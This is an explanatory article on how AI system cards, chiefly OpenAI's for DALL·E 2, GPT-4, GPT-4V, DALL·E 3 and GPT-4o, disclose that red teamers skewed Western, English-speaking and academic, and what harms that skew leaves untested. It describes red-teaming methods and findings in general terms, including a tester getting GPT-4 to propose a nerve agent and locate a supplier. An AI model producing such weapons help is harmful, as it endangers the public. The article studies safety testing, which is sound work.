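# Western, English-speaking and academic skew among AI red teamers: what system cards admit

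## System cards, red teaming and why the testers' backgrounds matter

A system card is a public document in which an AI developer describes a model's risks, the tests it ran before release and the safeguards it added. Much of that testing is red teaming, a structured effort to find a system's flaws by trying to make it fail. People do a good part of this work by hand, and what they find depends partly on which insults they recognise and which languages they can write in. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 and 2023 that the outside testers of its image generator DALL·E 2 and its language model GPT-4 tended to be highly educated and to have ties to Western, English-speaking countries.

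### What a system card contains and who reads it

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines system cards as descriptions of the "properties and risk profile" of AI systems. Many developers call the same kind of document by an older name, "model card". In principle, a model card covers only the trained model, while a system card covers the whole product, including the filters and tools around the model, but Brundage and colleagues note that each often covers material meant for the other.

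Developers write their own system cards, and the contents vary considerably between companies. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compares documents from five leading developers. OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation had the most extensive safety sections, with red teaming by several outside organisations, while Meta's Llama 4 documentation emphasised topics such as environmental footprint and fine-tuning. In a wider set of 100 model cards, technical categories appeared more than 90% of the time, but safety-critical ones often appeared less than half the time.

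System cards have also grown longer, though a longer card doesn't necessarily contain more about the testers. According to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), the assessment in the June 2024 card for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was six pages long, while the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview ran to more than 200 pages. Willison (2025) noted in a blog post, *System Card*, that the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic (2026) now also publishes short summaries of its assessments on a website.

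A system card's readers include users, insurers, investors and policymakers, most of whom have no other information about the testing. Regulators may also receive private periodic reports, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* states that its purpose is transparency and that its contents may help users understand the model's limitations. A card can also fulfil a legal duty to disclose under California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Brundage and colleagues are sceptical of how much outsiders can learn this way. They write that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or allows a reader to tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

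### Red teaming and the people who do it

Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace the term "red teaming" to the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in exercises. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". The practice spread to computer security, and from there to AI development.

A US executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, defined AI red teaming as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. These weaknesses range from discriminatory outputs to openings for misuse. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes this definition. A benchmark puts the same questions to every model, whereas a red teamer reads each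 answer and decides what to try next. The tester's knowledge therefore has far more influence on the result.

Company staff are one of several quite different groups that do this work. They know the model best and can start earliest, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may have little training in languages, history or other cultures. The researchers compare this to social media, where platforms that first relied on their own employees to spot harmful content often underestimated the harms that women and racial minorities faced.

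An external red teamer is a tester the developer does not employ, though it usually pays for the work and requires confidentiality. Some are experts the company invites individually, such as lawyers, doctors or people who know a region's politics. Others work for specialist firms or data vendors under contract. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, gives an idea of the mix. Six of its participants worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two belonged to independent red-teaming firms and two served government projects.

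Crowdworkers do small paid tasks, typically through an online platform. Anthropic had several hundred of them attack the model and rate its replies for an early project. Public events bring in volunteers; more than 2,000 people, including novices and children, took part at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2023. Such groups are larger than a panel of experts but have less time. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six red-teaming exercises and found that crowdworkers and event participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two of the exercises with experts lasted six or seven months. Testers with little time tended to return to whatever kind of failure was easiest to produce.

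In automated red teaming, one language model writes the attack prompts and a classifier grades the replies. Both can inherit the limits of the people behind them. Feffer and colleagues note that developers train these classifiers on existing collections of offensive text, which cover only certain kinds of offence. The prompts may also build on human work. For the image generator DALL·E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to produce many more prompts like the ones its red teamers had written, then built automated tests from the result. A subject that no red teamer had thought of would probably be missing from the larger set too.

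### From the choice of risks to the reader's conclusion

The developer first chooses which areas of risk to test. Ahmad and colleagues write that internal teams generally make the initial choices, because they know the model and have seen the early results, and that outside testers can then add to the list. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the risk that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL·E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. Anthropic's more recent *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists the evaluations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy first.

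Companies recruit red teamers according to the risks they choose to test. A company worried about biological weapons looks for biologists, and one worried about hacking looks for security specialists. Neither search is likely to find many people who know the ethnic insults of a small country, so such people can be left out without anyone intending it.

The testers then write prompts and evaluate the model's responses, which Ahmad and colleagues list as separate tasks. Some testers follow a detailed brief. Others receive open-ended instructions meant to encourage wide exploration, but in *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) warn that testers without specific guidance drift towards familiar weaknesses, and that their attacks often reflect their own experience.

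The testers' reports go back to the developer, which has to decide whether each example breaks one of its policies, whether to write a new policy where none applies, what to fix and what to publish. The organisers released specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, and released the full set of 38,961 attacks in only one. All six exercises revealed problems, and none led to a decision to withhold the model.

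A reader who uses a system card to judge a model's safety sees only the findings that survived every earlier step. If the card doesn't mention a harm, the testers may have looked for it and found nothing, or they may never have looked.

### Two ways to miss a failure

Testers who don't know a culture can miss a failure because they never try the input that triggers it, or because they don't recognise the harmful output when they see it. Suppose that in an imaginary country "lamplighters" is an insulting name for a religious minority, and an old rumour blames them for burning the capital's grain stores. A tester who has never lived there will not think to ask a chatbot about lamplighters. If the same tester happens to ask for a comic song about the capital, and the model writes a verse in which lamplighters set fire to a granary, the tester will mark it as safe because the verse looks harmless.

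These problems need different remedies. With more time and more prompts, testers might eventually find the song, but they still would not understand it. A reader from the country would recognize it in the transcripts, but only if the testers had asked a question that brought it up.

In *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) assembled 10,709 prompts for image generators, each describing an everyday scene that looks innocent in most of the world but carries a documented insult, political code or religious offence in one region. They had a language model score the scenes for harm from 0 to 10. Its scores were 0.82 points lower on average without cultural instructions than when it was told to judge as an anthropologist of the region concerned. The instructions made little difference on prompts whose harm is plain anywhere. The experiment is evidence that cultural context changes judgements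 of harm, but because the judges were AI personas, it is only indirect evidence about how human testers would perform.

Weidinger and colleagues had 225 red teamers hold 8,360 conversations with a model. When the task was to provoke hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, they compared members of that group with outsiders. Members judged that the model had broken the rules in 45% of cases. The figure for outsiders is 39% in the paper's table of results but 30% in its text, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap came mainly from hate speech, where the rates were 50% for members and 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the difference was not statistically significant.

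Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between how often group members and outsiders succeeded in their attacks. This is a fair objection to the idea that only insiders can find failures, but it does not settle the matter, because the instructions told every red teamer which group to target. In the lamplighter case, the hard part is knowing that there is a target at all. The study also defined groups by gender and race, and all the attacks were in English.

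*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, by Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), gives a broader estimate of the recognition problem. They reanalysed existing collections of safety ratings and sorted the raters' countries into four groups by values measured in an international survey. In most of the collections, roughly 10% of the items were rated unsafe by only one group, so each of those items would have passed if that group had been left out. They call this a rough estimate, and it falls to about 3% on a stricter threshold. They also found language models unreliable as substitutes for the missing raters.

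### What "diverse testers" can mean

Tester composition covers the number of testers and their professions, education, countries, languages and demographic traits. The phrase "diverse testers" does not distinguish between these. For example, a chemist who grew up in Kenya and speaks Swahili might now live in Boston, where she earned her doctorate. If she spent a week testing in English what a model knows about toxic compounds, the developer could truthfully include Kenya and Swahili in its lists of testers' countries and languages, even though she never used Swahili with the model or asked it about Kenya.

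Saakyan and colleagues distinguish country of birth, current residence, longest residence and nationality. They consider birth or longest residence the better guides to a person's cultural background, because recent migrants may not yet have absorbed the norms of their new country, and people with two passports may report whichever one earns them more on a crowdwork platform. The choice of measure can affect how diverse a group of raters appears. In DIVE, one of the collections they examined, all the raters lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, but they had been born in more than ten countries.

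The languages testers speak are also separate from the languages they test in. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes most testing as limited to English. Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025) names a list of supported languages among the items that California requires developers to publish, but a company can support a language in which nobody has tried to break the model.

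Profession matters because some harms take training to recognise. Weidinger and colleagues, for example, had medical professionals judge the conversations about medicine. The effect of education is less clear, but highly educated testers probably write mostly in the standard form of a language, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) raises the concern that red teaming often sidelines harms to speakers of dialects. A panel with many nationalities could therefore still consist almost entirely of graduates who write in similar ways.

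Skew means that the mix of testers differs from the mix of people who use the model or are affected by it. Counting the testers' countries will not reveal it. In another of the collections that Saakyan and colleagues reviewed, the raters lived in more than ten countries, but 97% of them came from a single cultural zone, a cluster of countries with similar values. Skew is not always a fault. A panel testing whether a model helps with chemical weapons should be full of chemists, and a working recipe is as dangerous in one country as in another. The same panel would be a poor choice for judging political rumours.

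A coverage claim is a statement that testing covered a given range of risks, languages or users. Some are explicit, such as a company's statement that it tested a model for hate speech in twenty languages. More often the claim is implied. For example, a launch announcement may mention testers from many countries, which leads readers to assume that they examined how the model behaves in each one. Feffer and colleagues recommend that developers also name the significant risk areas that their testers chose not to examine.

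## What OpenAI admitted about the testers of DALL·E 2 and GPT-4

Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI has run external red teaming on its leading models since DALL·E 2. The company released that image generator in April 2022, together with a document called "DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations". OpenAI later linked to this document as a system card in its *DALL·E 3 System Card*. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, with a system card attached to its technical report. In both the DALL·E 2 document and the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI admitted that the people doing its safety work came from a narrow range of backgrounds.

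### The 23 outside testers of DALL·E 2

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). Lama Ahmad, who led the company's expert red teaming for GPT-4, told the Californian broadcaster KQED that OpenAI had worked with researchers from universities and civil society organisations before it deployed DALL·E. Ahmad said they had already thought hard about problems such as disinformation, bias, violent content and harmful imagery around children.

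One of the group's main recommendations was to open DALL·E 2 only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI followed it. About 400 people had access at the time of Vox's report. Some were employees and board members, and the rest were academics and artists the company had picked. None could use the images commercially. OpenAI had been less careful with GPT-3, its earlier text generator. Some companies were already using it commercially while scholars were still examining its bias against Muslims and other groups.

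The recommendation probably reduced misuse. It also meant that the first users outside the test were a small group that the company had chosen, some of them academics like the testers. If the 23 testers had overlooked an insult known only in one country, there was little chance that the first 400 users would include someone from that country who could notice it. OpenAI listed the way it prioritised access as one of the biases the preview introduced.

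Researchers in the United States had long studied the problems that OpenAI published. Its document illustrated gender and racial bias with the images DALL·E 2 drew when asked for lawyers or a flight attendant. OpenAI had also tried removing sexual images from the training data, partly to protect women, and found that the model then drew fewer women overall. It is unclear which of these problems the 23 testers found and which OpenAI's staff found.

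Later in 2022, outside researchers noticed that OpenAI seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to users' DALL·E 2 requests without telling them, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. If so, the correction could only help groups that someone at OpenAI had thought of.

### What OpenAI conceded about its own staff

The 2022 document also described the employees who monitored how people used DALL·E 2. Centific, a company that sells data services to AI developers, reproduces the passage on its web page *A Solution to DALL·E 2’s AI Bias Problem*. OpenAI wrote that its safety analysts were mostly in the United States and that it hired them partly for their English skills. They were therefore "less well equipped to analyze content across international contexts", and also across some local contexts within the United States. OpenAI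 added that the monitoring team had more experience with, and agreed more about, some kinds of harm than others.

This matters for the outside testers because monitoring is supposed to catch what testing misses. Speaking to Vox, OpenAI's head of policy research defended the limited release on these grounds, saying that "there's a lot you can't predict" before people use a system. But a second check adds much less if it has the same gaps as the first. Suppose testers and monitors each catch half of all failures. A quarter of the failures get past both if the two checks are independent, but half do if the monitors catch the same ones as the testers. An analyst in San Francisco who reads only English would probably approve the song about lamplighters and the burning granary for the same reason the tester did.

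OpenAI also counted among the preview's biases its choices about whom to design the system for, which risks to deal with first, and how to filter written requests and uploaded pictures. Staff made these choices, so a more varied panel of outside testers would have corrected them only if staff had acted on what the panel said.

### How OpenAI recruited the testers of GPT-4

In August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that there were more than 50. Most worked in one or more of these fields: fairness, alignment research (how to make AI systems do what people intend), trust and safety at technology companies, disinformation and misinformation, chemistry, biological risks, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare.

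OpenAI says it chose these areas partly because earlier models had shown risks there and partly because users were increasingly interested in applying language models to them. In each area, it approached people who had done research or had relevant experience. OpenAI therefore based its choice of both areas and people on what researchers and existing users had already done.

Most of what the public knows about the testers' working conditions comes from the press. For *OpenAI's red team*, a report in the *Financial Times*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model over several months, and most were paid about $100 an hour. If all 50 testers worked similar hours, the panel spent 500 to 2,000 hours in total on subjects ranging from nerve agents to schoolwork, or roughly three months to a year of full-time work for one person.

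The experts could use an early version of GPT-4 with few safeguards as well as later versions with more. OpenAI began with a hypothesis about which areas were most dangerous, tested those and adjusted as it went. The problems the experts found guided its safety research and further rounds of testing. OpenAI also built automated measurements of how often the model produced forbidden content in areas it had identified as high risk or was already working to fix. A subject that none of the experts raised in the first months therefore had less chance of receiving a safeguard, a second round of testing or a measurement.

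OpenAI's employees also attacked the model, and the acknowledgements of the technical report list about 60 of them as "adversarial testers" (OpenAI, 2023). The acknowledgements also name 41 outside testers, without their employers or countries, and leave at least ten others unnamed. The admission about backgrounds covers only the outside experts, although the employees outnumbered them or came close to it.

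### The four sentences about backgrounds

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI says that it chose testers for their prior research or experience. It says the group therefore had "a bias towards groups with specific educational and professional backgrounds", such as people with significant higher education or experience in industry.

The rule led to this, even though it was open to anyone with the right experience, because in most of the thirteen fields people can get that experience only at a university or a company. Somebody with a research record in biological risk almost certainly has a graduate degree, and somebody with experience of trust and safety has usually worked for a large online platform. A market trader who has seen many kinds of mobile payment fraud knows a lot about one of the risks of a persuasive chatbot, but she has probably not published anything about it, and OpenAI would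 have had no obvious way to find her.

OpenAI also writes that participants "typically have ties to English-speaking, Western countries", and it names the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. "Ties" is vague and could mean citizenship, residence, an employer or a degree, so it would cover both a lifelong resident of Ohio and a Kenyan chemist in Boston.

The selection rule does not mention countries, and the card does not explain why the rule produced this result. It could have done so without anyone preferring Western testers. A likely reason is that some of the chosen fields were small and had grown up around a few institutions. Alignment research and trust and safety, for example, are concentrated near the companies that hire for them. OpenAI also contacted the experts itself, and a company in San Francisco is more likely to know about researchers who publish in English and attend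 the same conferences as its staff.

In the third sentence OpenAI accepts that its selection of testers "introduces some biases". These probably influenced how the testers interpreted particular risks and how they probed the model's politics, values and default behaviour. This is the most useful part of the admission because it covers both ways testers can miss a failure. They may not recognise harmful output, or they may not provoke it.

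A model's default behaviour is what it does when the user leaves something open. In one example from the card, an ordinary request led an early version of GPT-4 to write about a marriage between a man and a woman. OpenAI presents this as a bias about sexuality and the norms of marriage. Readers in many countries would not have seen anything to report, but they might have noticed assumptions about whether the couple chose each other or would live with the husband's parents. Testers tend to notice a default when it differs from what they expect, and their expectations depend on where they have lived.

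The same applies to values. OpenAI reports that some versions of the model tended to hedge when asked whether women should be allowed to vote, and counts this as inappropriate. Few people anywhere would disagree. But on other questions, a cautious answer may seem evasive in one country and polite in another. A panel from three or four similar countries would probably agree on a verdict that a wider panel would dispute, and that agreement would make the finding look more reliable than it was.

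OpenAI thinks its way of finding researchers probably favoured risks that are "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". This bias can reinforce itself from one model to the next. Researchers study a risk, a company recruits them, they find examples of it, and the company consults the record of those examples when it chooses areas for the next model. A rumour about lamplighters that nobody has written about in an academic journal would be left out of this process.

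The rule worked well for some subjects. Murgia reports that Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, got GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. White then connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place to have the compound made. Few people without training in chemistry could have designed that test or judged its result. In their work on weapons, the red teamers also compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on the same questions and found that the model could save several hours of research without a loss of accuracy. The rule mainly weakens testing on politics, values and defaults, the subjects that OpenAI itself named.

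### The testers named in the press

Murgia lists fourteen members of the panel with their employers and countries, and describes those interviewed as "largely based in the U.S. and Europe".

| Country given by Murgia | Testers |
|---|---|
| United States | Heather Frase (Georgetown University), Dan Hendrycks (University of California, Berkeley), Lauren Kahn (Council on Foreign Relations), Sara Kingsley and Maarten Sap (Carnegie Mellon University), Nathan Labenz (the video start-up Waymark), Anna Mills (College of Marin), Aviv Ovadya (Harvard University), Andrew White (University of Rochester) |
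| United States and Iran | Roya Pakzad (the nonprofit Taraaz) |
| Spain | José Hernández-Orallo and Lexin Zhou (Universitat Politècnica de València) |
| United Kingdom | Paul Röttger (Oxford Internet Institute) |
| Kenya | Boru Gollo (the law firm TripleOKlaw) |

Eleven of the fourteen people on the list had a link to the United States or the United Kingdom, and ten worked or studied at a university or college. None were based in Latin America, South Asia or East Asia. This fits OpenAI's description well, but the list is not a random sample. It covers about a quarter of the panel and includes only people willing to talk to a British newspaper. The countries given also appear to be where people worked, which may not be where they grew up.

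Two of the fourteen came from Carnegie Mellon and two from one institute in Valencia. OpenAI may have found people through research groups, or some testers may have suggested their colleagues. Either method would quickly fill a panel with qualified people, but it would also tend to bring in people who had read the same papers and worried about the same risks.

The exceptions show what a different background can add. Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi for bias about gender, race and religion, and in particular about head coverings. Its Farsi answers contained more invented names, numbers and events than its English ones. A tester who could not read Farsi could not have made that comparison. The model also produced open stereotypes about marginalised groups, and later versions still did.

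Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester, according to Murgia. He found that the model could be prejudiced when asked about particular groups, and said that at one point "it acted like a white person talking to me". His comment is partly about tone, which an automated test for insulting words might well miss. If Gollo worked the same hours as the other testers, he spent about one working week or less with the model, which is too little time for one person to cover Kenya, let alone the rest of Africa.

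The two testers in Valencia are a more limited exception. They widened the panel's geography, since Spain is outside the three countries that OpenAI named and English is not its main language. But their expertise was in evaluating AI systems and making them more socially useful, and Murgia does not mention them testing the model in Spanish or asking it about Spanish politics.

Some of the testers' most relevant knowledge came from their private lives. In a footnote to the card, OpenAI explains that it uses "expert" for expertise informed by both domain knowledge and lived experience. Sap, who studies toxic language in AI models, is an example. Sap told Murgia, "I'm a queer person", and described trying hard to get GPT-4 to recommend conversion therapy, a discredited attempt to change someone's sexuality. The model pushed back even when Sap pretended to be religious or to come from the American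 South. Sap evidently drew on personal experience in choosing this test, but the personas were American, and a tester from Lagos or Jakarta would probably have chosen different ones.

The footnote therefore describes something real, but it does not change who could join. Sap was also an assistant professor, and Pakzad ran her own research organisation. OpenAI chose people for their research or experience in the risk areas, and some of them also happened to have lived experience. The card does not report that anyone was invited for lived experience alone.

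Many of the testers thought well of the exercise. Sap said OpenAI had done a "pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity, and Kahn, who examined how the model might help with attacks on military systems, found its answers considerably safer by the end. These opinions deserve weight on the subjects the testers knew, but they are weaker evidence about everything else, because people who share a blind spot will all think the testing was thorough.

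### An admission without numbers

OpenAI was blunter about its staff in 2022 than about its outside experts in 2023. It wrote that the DALL·E 2 analysts were less able to do part of their job because of their location and the hiring criterion. Of the GPT-4 testers it wrote only that their backgrounds "likely influenced" how they worked, which need not mean they worked less well. In 2022 OpenAI also acknowledged that some communities inside the United States might be unfamiliar to its analysts. In 2023 it grouped English-speaking Western countries together, so a tester from Toronto and one from rural Mississippi would count the same.

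The comparison has limits, since monitoring and red teaming are different jobs. In the earlier passage about staff, OpenAI said that its choice of which risks to prioritise was a source of bias. It was more precise in the GPT-4 card, where it said that the priorities of academics and AI companies had prevailed.

Many readers of the GPT-4 card may have missed the admission. OpenAI writes in the overview that it engaged more than 50 experts to gain "a more robust understanding" of the model and its risks, but it doesn't discuss their backgrounds until three pages later, in a description of methods. Someone who read only the overview would have no reason to doubt that the group was varied.

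The passage contains no figures. "Typically" would be accurate whether 30 or 48 of 50 testers had ties to the West. OpenAI also doesn't say how many testers spoke a second language or used one in the tests. To judge whether GPT-4 can be trusted on Indian politics, a reader needs to know how many testers understood the subject, and from the passage it could be none or five. Murgia's remark that there was one African tester is more informative on this point than OpenAI's admission. A larger total, such as the more than 100 outside testers that OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports, would not have filled this gap.

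It is harder to blame OpenAI for not estimating what the testers missed, because nobody can count failures that haven't been found. A company can get a partial estimate by giving the same task to two groups with different backgrounds and counting the failures that only one group finds. But 50 people spread over thirteen fields is about four per field, too few to split into groups and compare. To measure the skew, OpenAI would have needed a considerably larger panel or fewer subjects.

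The passage offers no remedy for this skew. OpenAI goes straight on to explain how it reduced the risks that the experts had found. It describes several rounds of red teaming over about half a year, so it could have used a later round to bring in people whom the first had left out. It could also have told readers which findings to treat with caution, instead of leaving them to judge for themselves.

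Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI calls the red teaming exercise very useful for gaining insight into a new model, but "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". It warns that its examples are "cherry picked" and says it is looking for clearer terms than "red teaming", partly to avoid giving false assurance. Red teamers found some signs that GPT-4 could write text favourable to autocratic governments in several languages, and OpenAI says more testing is needed to establish whether the choice of language makes a difference.

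These statements protect OpenAI from the charge that it claimed to have tested everything, but they are less useful to a reader than the four sentences about the testers' backgrounds because they don't indicate where the gaps in testing might be. If the testers were mostly Western graduates, the gaps are more likely to be in other languages, in other countries' politics and in the experience of people who never went to university.

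Measuring a model's abilities across languages is much simpler. For the technical report, OpenAI used a machine translation service to convert a multiple-choice exam into languages including Marathi, Latvian and Welsh, then scored GPT-4's answers automatically. It noted that the translations sometimes lost subtle information. This method can test what the model knows in Welsh, but because it doesn't require anyone who speaks Welsh, it cannot establish whether a Welsh speaker would find the model's jokes offensive.

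In another footnote in the same card, OpenAI says that it does not mean its list of twelve kinds of risk it explored as an ideal classification, but grants that saying so does not stop the list from "valorizing some perspectives and framings". The same reasoning applies to its disclosure that the testers came mostly from Western universities and companies, which made the results easier to interpret but did not change who produced them.

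OpenAI later loosened the rule that had produced the skew. When it set up a standing pool of outside testers, it told applicants on its *Red Teaming Network* page that they did not need prior experience with AI systems. The fields it sought now included anthropology, sociology, political science and linguistics. People could also apply instead of waiting for the company to find them. The mobile payments expert in the market could in principle have applied, but only if she had heard of the network and could fill in the form.

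## How the admission gave way to counts of countries and languages

OpenAI announced its Red Teaming Network on 19 September 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Members almost certainly joined too late to test the next two models, whose system cards OpenAI published within two weeks. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI had admitted that its choice of testers favoured people with particular educational and professional backgrounds. It neither repeated nor withdrew this admission in its cards for GPT-4V, DALL·E 3, GPT-4o and Sora, but in the last two it gave numbers instead.

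| Model | Card published | Outside testers | Where they came from | Languages | People thanked by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | More than 50 | "Typically" ties to English-speaking, Western countries | Not stated | 41 |
| GPT-4V | September 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 25 |
| DALL·E 3 | October 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 16 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | More than 100 | "Geographic backgrounds" of 29 countries | 45 | 97 |
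| Sora | December 2024 | Not stated | "Located in" nine countries | Not stated | 20 |

### GPT-4V: names without backgrounds

GPT-4V is the version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), outside experts focused on the new image features and gave especially useful feedback in six areas: science, medical advice, stereotypes, disinformation, hateful content and weaknesses in how the model handled images. OpenAI mentions the professional training of only one group, medically trained testers, who asked about scans and other images as both patients and professionals might. They found the answers inconsistent, and OpenAI concluded that the model was unfit for any medical purpose.

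OpenAI thanks 25 people by name but doesn't give their employers, countries or languages, and it says nothing else about who the testers were. Three of them, Lauren Kahn, Aviv Ovadya and Paul Röttger, were also among the fourteen GPT-4 testers whom Murgia listed in the *Financial Times*. OpenAI does say that the work built on the red teaming of GPT-4, so a reader could assume that the earlier admission still applied, but the new card doesn't mention it.

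The findings on hateful content show why the omission matters. GPT-4V could explain the historical meaning of the Templar cross but not its adoption by hate groups in the United States. It usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising a group when the user supplied only a picture. Testers can find such a failure only if they know what the symbol means. OpenAI mentions no country except the United States in this passage, and readers can't tell whether anyone tried symbols from elsewhere.

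In its plans, OpenAI called it increasingly critical to improve performance in the languages of "global users" and to recognise images that matter to people around the world. These are goals for the model, and nothing in the card indicates that the testers could have judged progress towards them.

Some people outside the expert panel also influenced the release. Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for people with impaired vision, tried GPT-4V with nearly 200 blind and low-vision users, and later with 16,000. The users reported errors such as an invented item on a menu. Many also asked for descriptions of people's faces, which OpenAI was wary of because of privacy and bias. In response, OpenAI began designing a way for the model to describe faces without identifying anyone, whereas sighted privacy experts might well have recommended that the model simply refuse.

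### DALL·E 3: a Western point of view in the images

In the DALL·E 3 card of 3 October 2023, OpenAI wrote that red teaming was "not intended to be a comprehensive assessment of all possible risks". It thanked 16 testers, seven of whom also appear in the GPT-4V card, and again did not describe their backgrounds.

The word "Western" appears again in this card, but OpenAI uses it to describe the model. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young, and OpenAI saw that it tended more generally towards a Western point of view.

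A company can measure skew in images by generating many of them and counting who appears. OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from early users, found the skew, and changed the instructions that ChatGPT follows when it rewrites a user's request. Skew among testers is much harder to see because it results in prompts that nobody writes and insults that nobody recognises. A panel of Californians could easily have noticed that DALL·E 3 drew too many white veterinarians and still have seen nothing wrong with a drawing of lamplighters beside a burning granary.

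Testers' backgrounds also affect how well they can judge a correction. In one OpenAI example, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park changed both the man's appearance and the blurred scenery behind him. Someone who has lived in Japan can judge better than most people whether the new scenery looks like a Japanese park or a foreigner's idea of one. OpenAI concedes that its default mix of people may not match the population of any particular culture or region.

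The testers also tried to forge official documents with DALL·E 3 and concluded that the model was not very good at it. OpenAI prints one example, a birth certificate from Missouri. The testers may also have tried documents from other countries, but this example doesn't show how the model would have done with a simpler document from one of them.

### Whom the Red Teaming Network sought

OpenAI planned to call on members of the network who suited each project, instead of recruiting again before each major release. It listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, cybersecurity, finance, child safety and biometrics. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE welcomed the invitation to people outside AI, and speculated that OpenAI was responding to complaints about inaccurate answers or to competition from Google.

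The selection criteria addressed most of the skew OpenAI had admitted among GPT-4's red teamers. OpenAI said it was prioritizing diversity of geography and field. It also looked for fluency in more than one language and for people from "traditionally underrepresented groups". But expertise remained first on the list, and OpenAI published no targets for the other criteria, so a panel could satisfy them all by adding a few people to the usual group of academics.

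OpenAI paid members for each project and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Members could commit as little as five hours a year, whereas the GPT-4 testers interviewed by the Financial Times had each spent 10 to 40 hours. A low minimum helps people with ordinary jobs take part, but it also limits what they can find, since a newcomer could spend all five hours learning how to get around a model's refusals. Members could discuss methods with each other between projects, which probably helped beginners but may also have taught them to look for the same things.

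OpenAI chose who tested each model. It told applicants that they should not expect to work on every model, and promised to "emphasize new perspectives" in later rounds. The network's make-up is therefore a poor guide to that of any one panel, since a network with members in forty countries could still supply a model with testers from only five.

Applications closed on 1 December 2023, and the page still showed them as closed in November 2026. It does not give the number of people who applied or joined. In a 2024 talk, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI called diverse perspectives essential. The summary in OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024) explains this as a need for experts from various fields. Audience members raised cultural and geopolitical context in their questions.

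### The GPT-4o panel

GPT-4o added spoken conversation to text and images. In the model's card of 8 August 2024, OpenAI reported working with more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and represented "geographic backgrounds of 29 different countries". They worked from early March to late June.

The testing had four phases. In the first, ten people tried an early version that accepted only text and sound. Thirty then tested a version with the first safeguards that also accepted images. In the third phase, 65 testers examined improved safeguards in longer conversations. In the fourth, 65 used near-final versions through the iPhone app.

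These figures add up to 170, so some people probably took part in more than one phase. In Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, one tester describes receiving five or six versions of GPT-4o over three months, with specific functions to test in each. OpenAI doesn't break down the countries or languages by phase, so all ten of the first testers, who had the earliest chance to steer the project, could have come from one country.

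In a footnote, OpenAI lists the testers' 26 self-reported fields of expertise. They are the same fields, in the same order, as in the network's advertisement. Many of the testers probably came through the network and chose their fields from OpenAI's list instead of describing their expertise in their own words. If so, a tester whose most useful knowledge was of caste or village politics would have had to report it as sociology or political science.

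Language was a small part of the published findings. "Multilingual observations" comes last in OpenAI's list of thirteen testing categories. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o sometimes spoke languages other than English with a non-native accent, which only a tester who knew the language well would notice. OpenAI splits its results for the filter that stops the model from imitating a user's voice into English and "Non-English". The filter's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in all other languages combined. That combined figure could hide many false alarms in a single language. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter may cut off harmless conversations more often when they are not in English.

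OpenAI also tested whether a speaker's accent affected the model's refusals, using 27 voices from a wide range of countries, and found that it did not. All the voices spoke English, so the test is good evidence that a Nigerian speaking English will get the same safeguards as an American, but it cannot show whether those safeguards hold when the Nigerian switches to Yoruba.

A separate team tested GPT-4o in Yoruba and four other African languages. The model scored 94.8% on school science questions in English and 65.8% on their Yoruba translations. OpenAI names each language, the number of questions and the score. These tests measure knowledge rather than safety, but OpenAI could have reported the red team's languages as precisely.

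The count of 29 countries also covers only the external red teamers. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people, all in the United States, to measure how well GPT-4o's voice could change political opinions.

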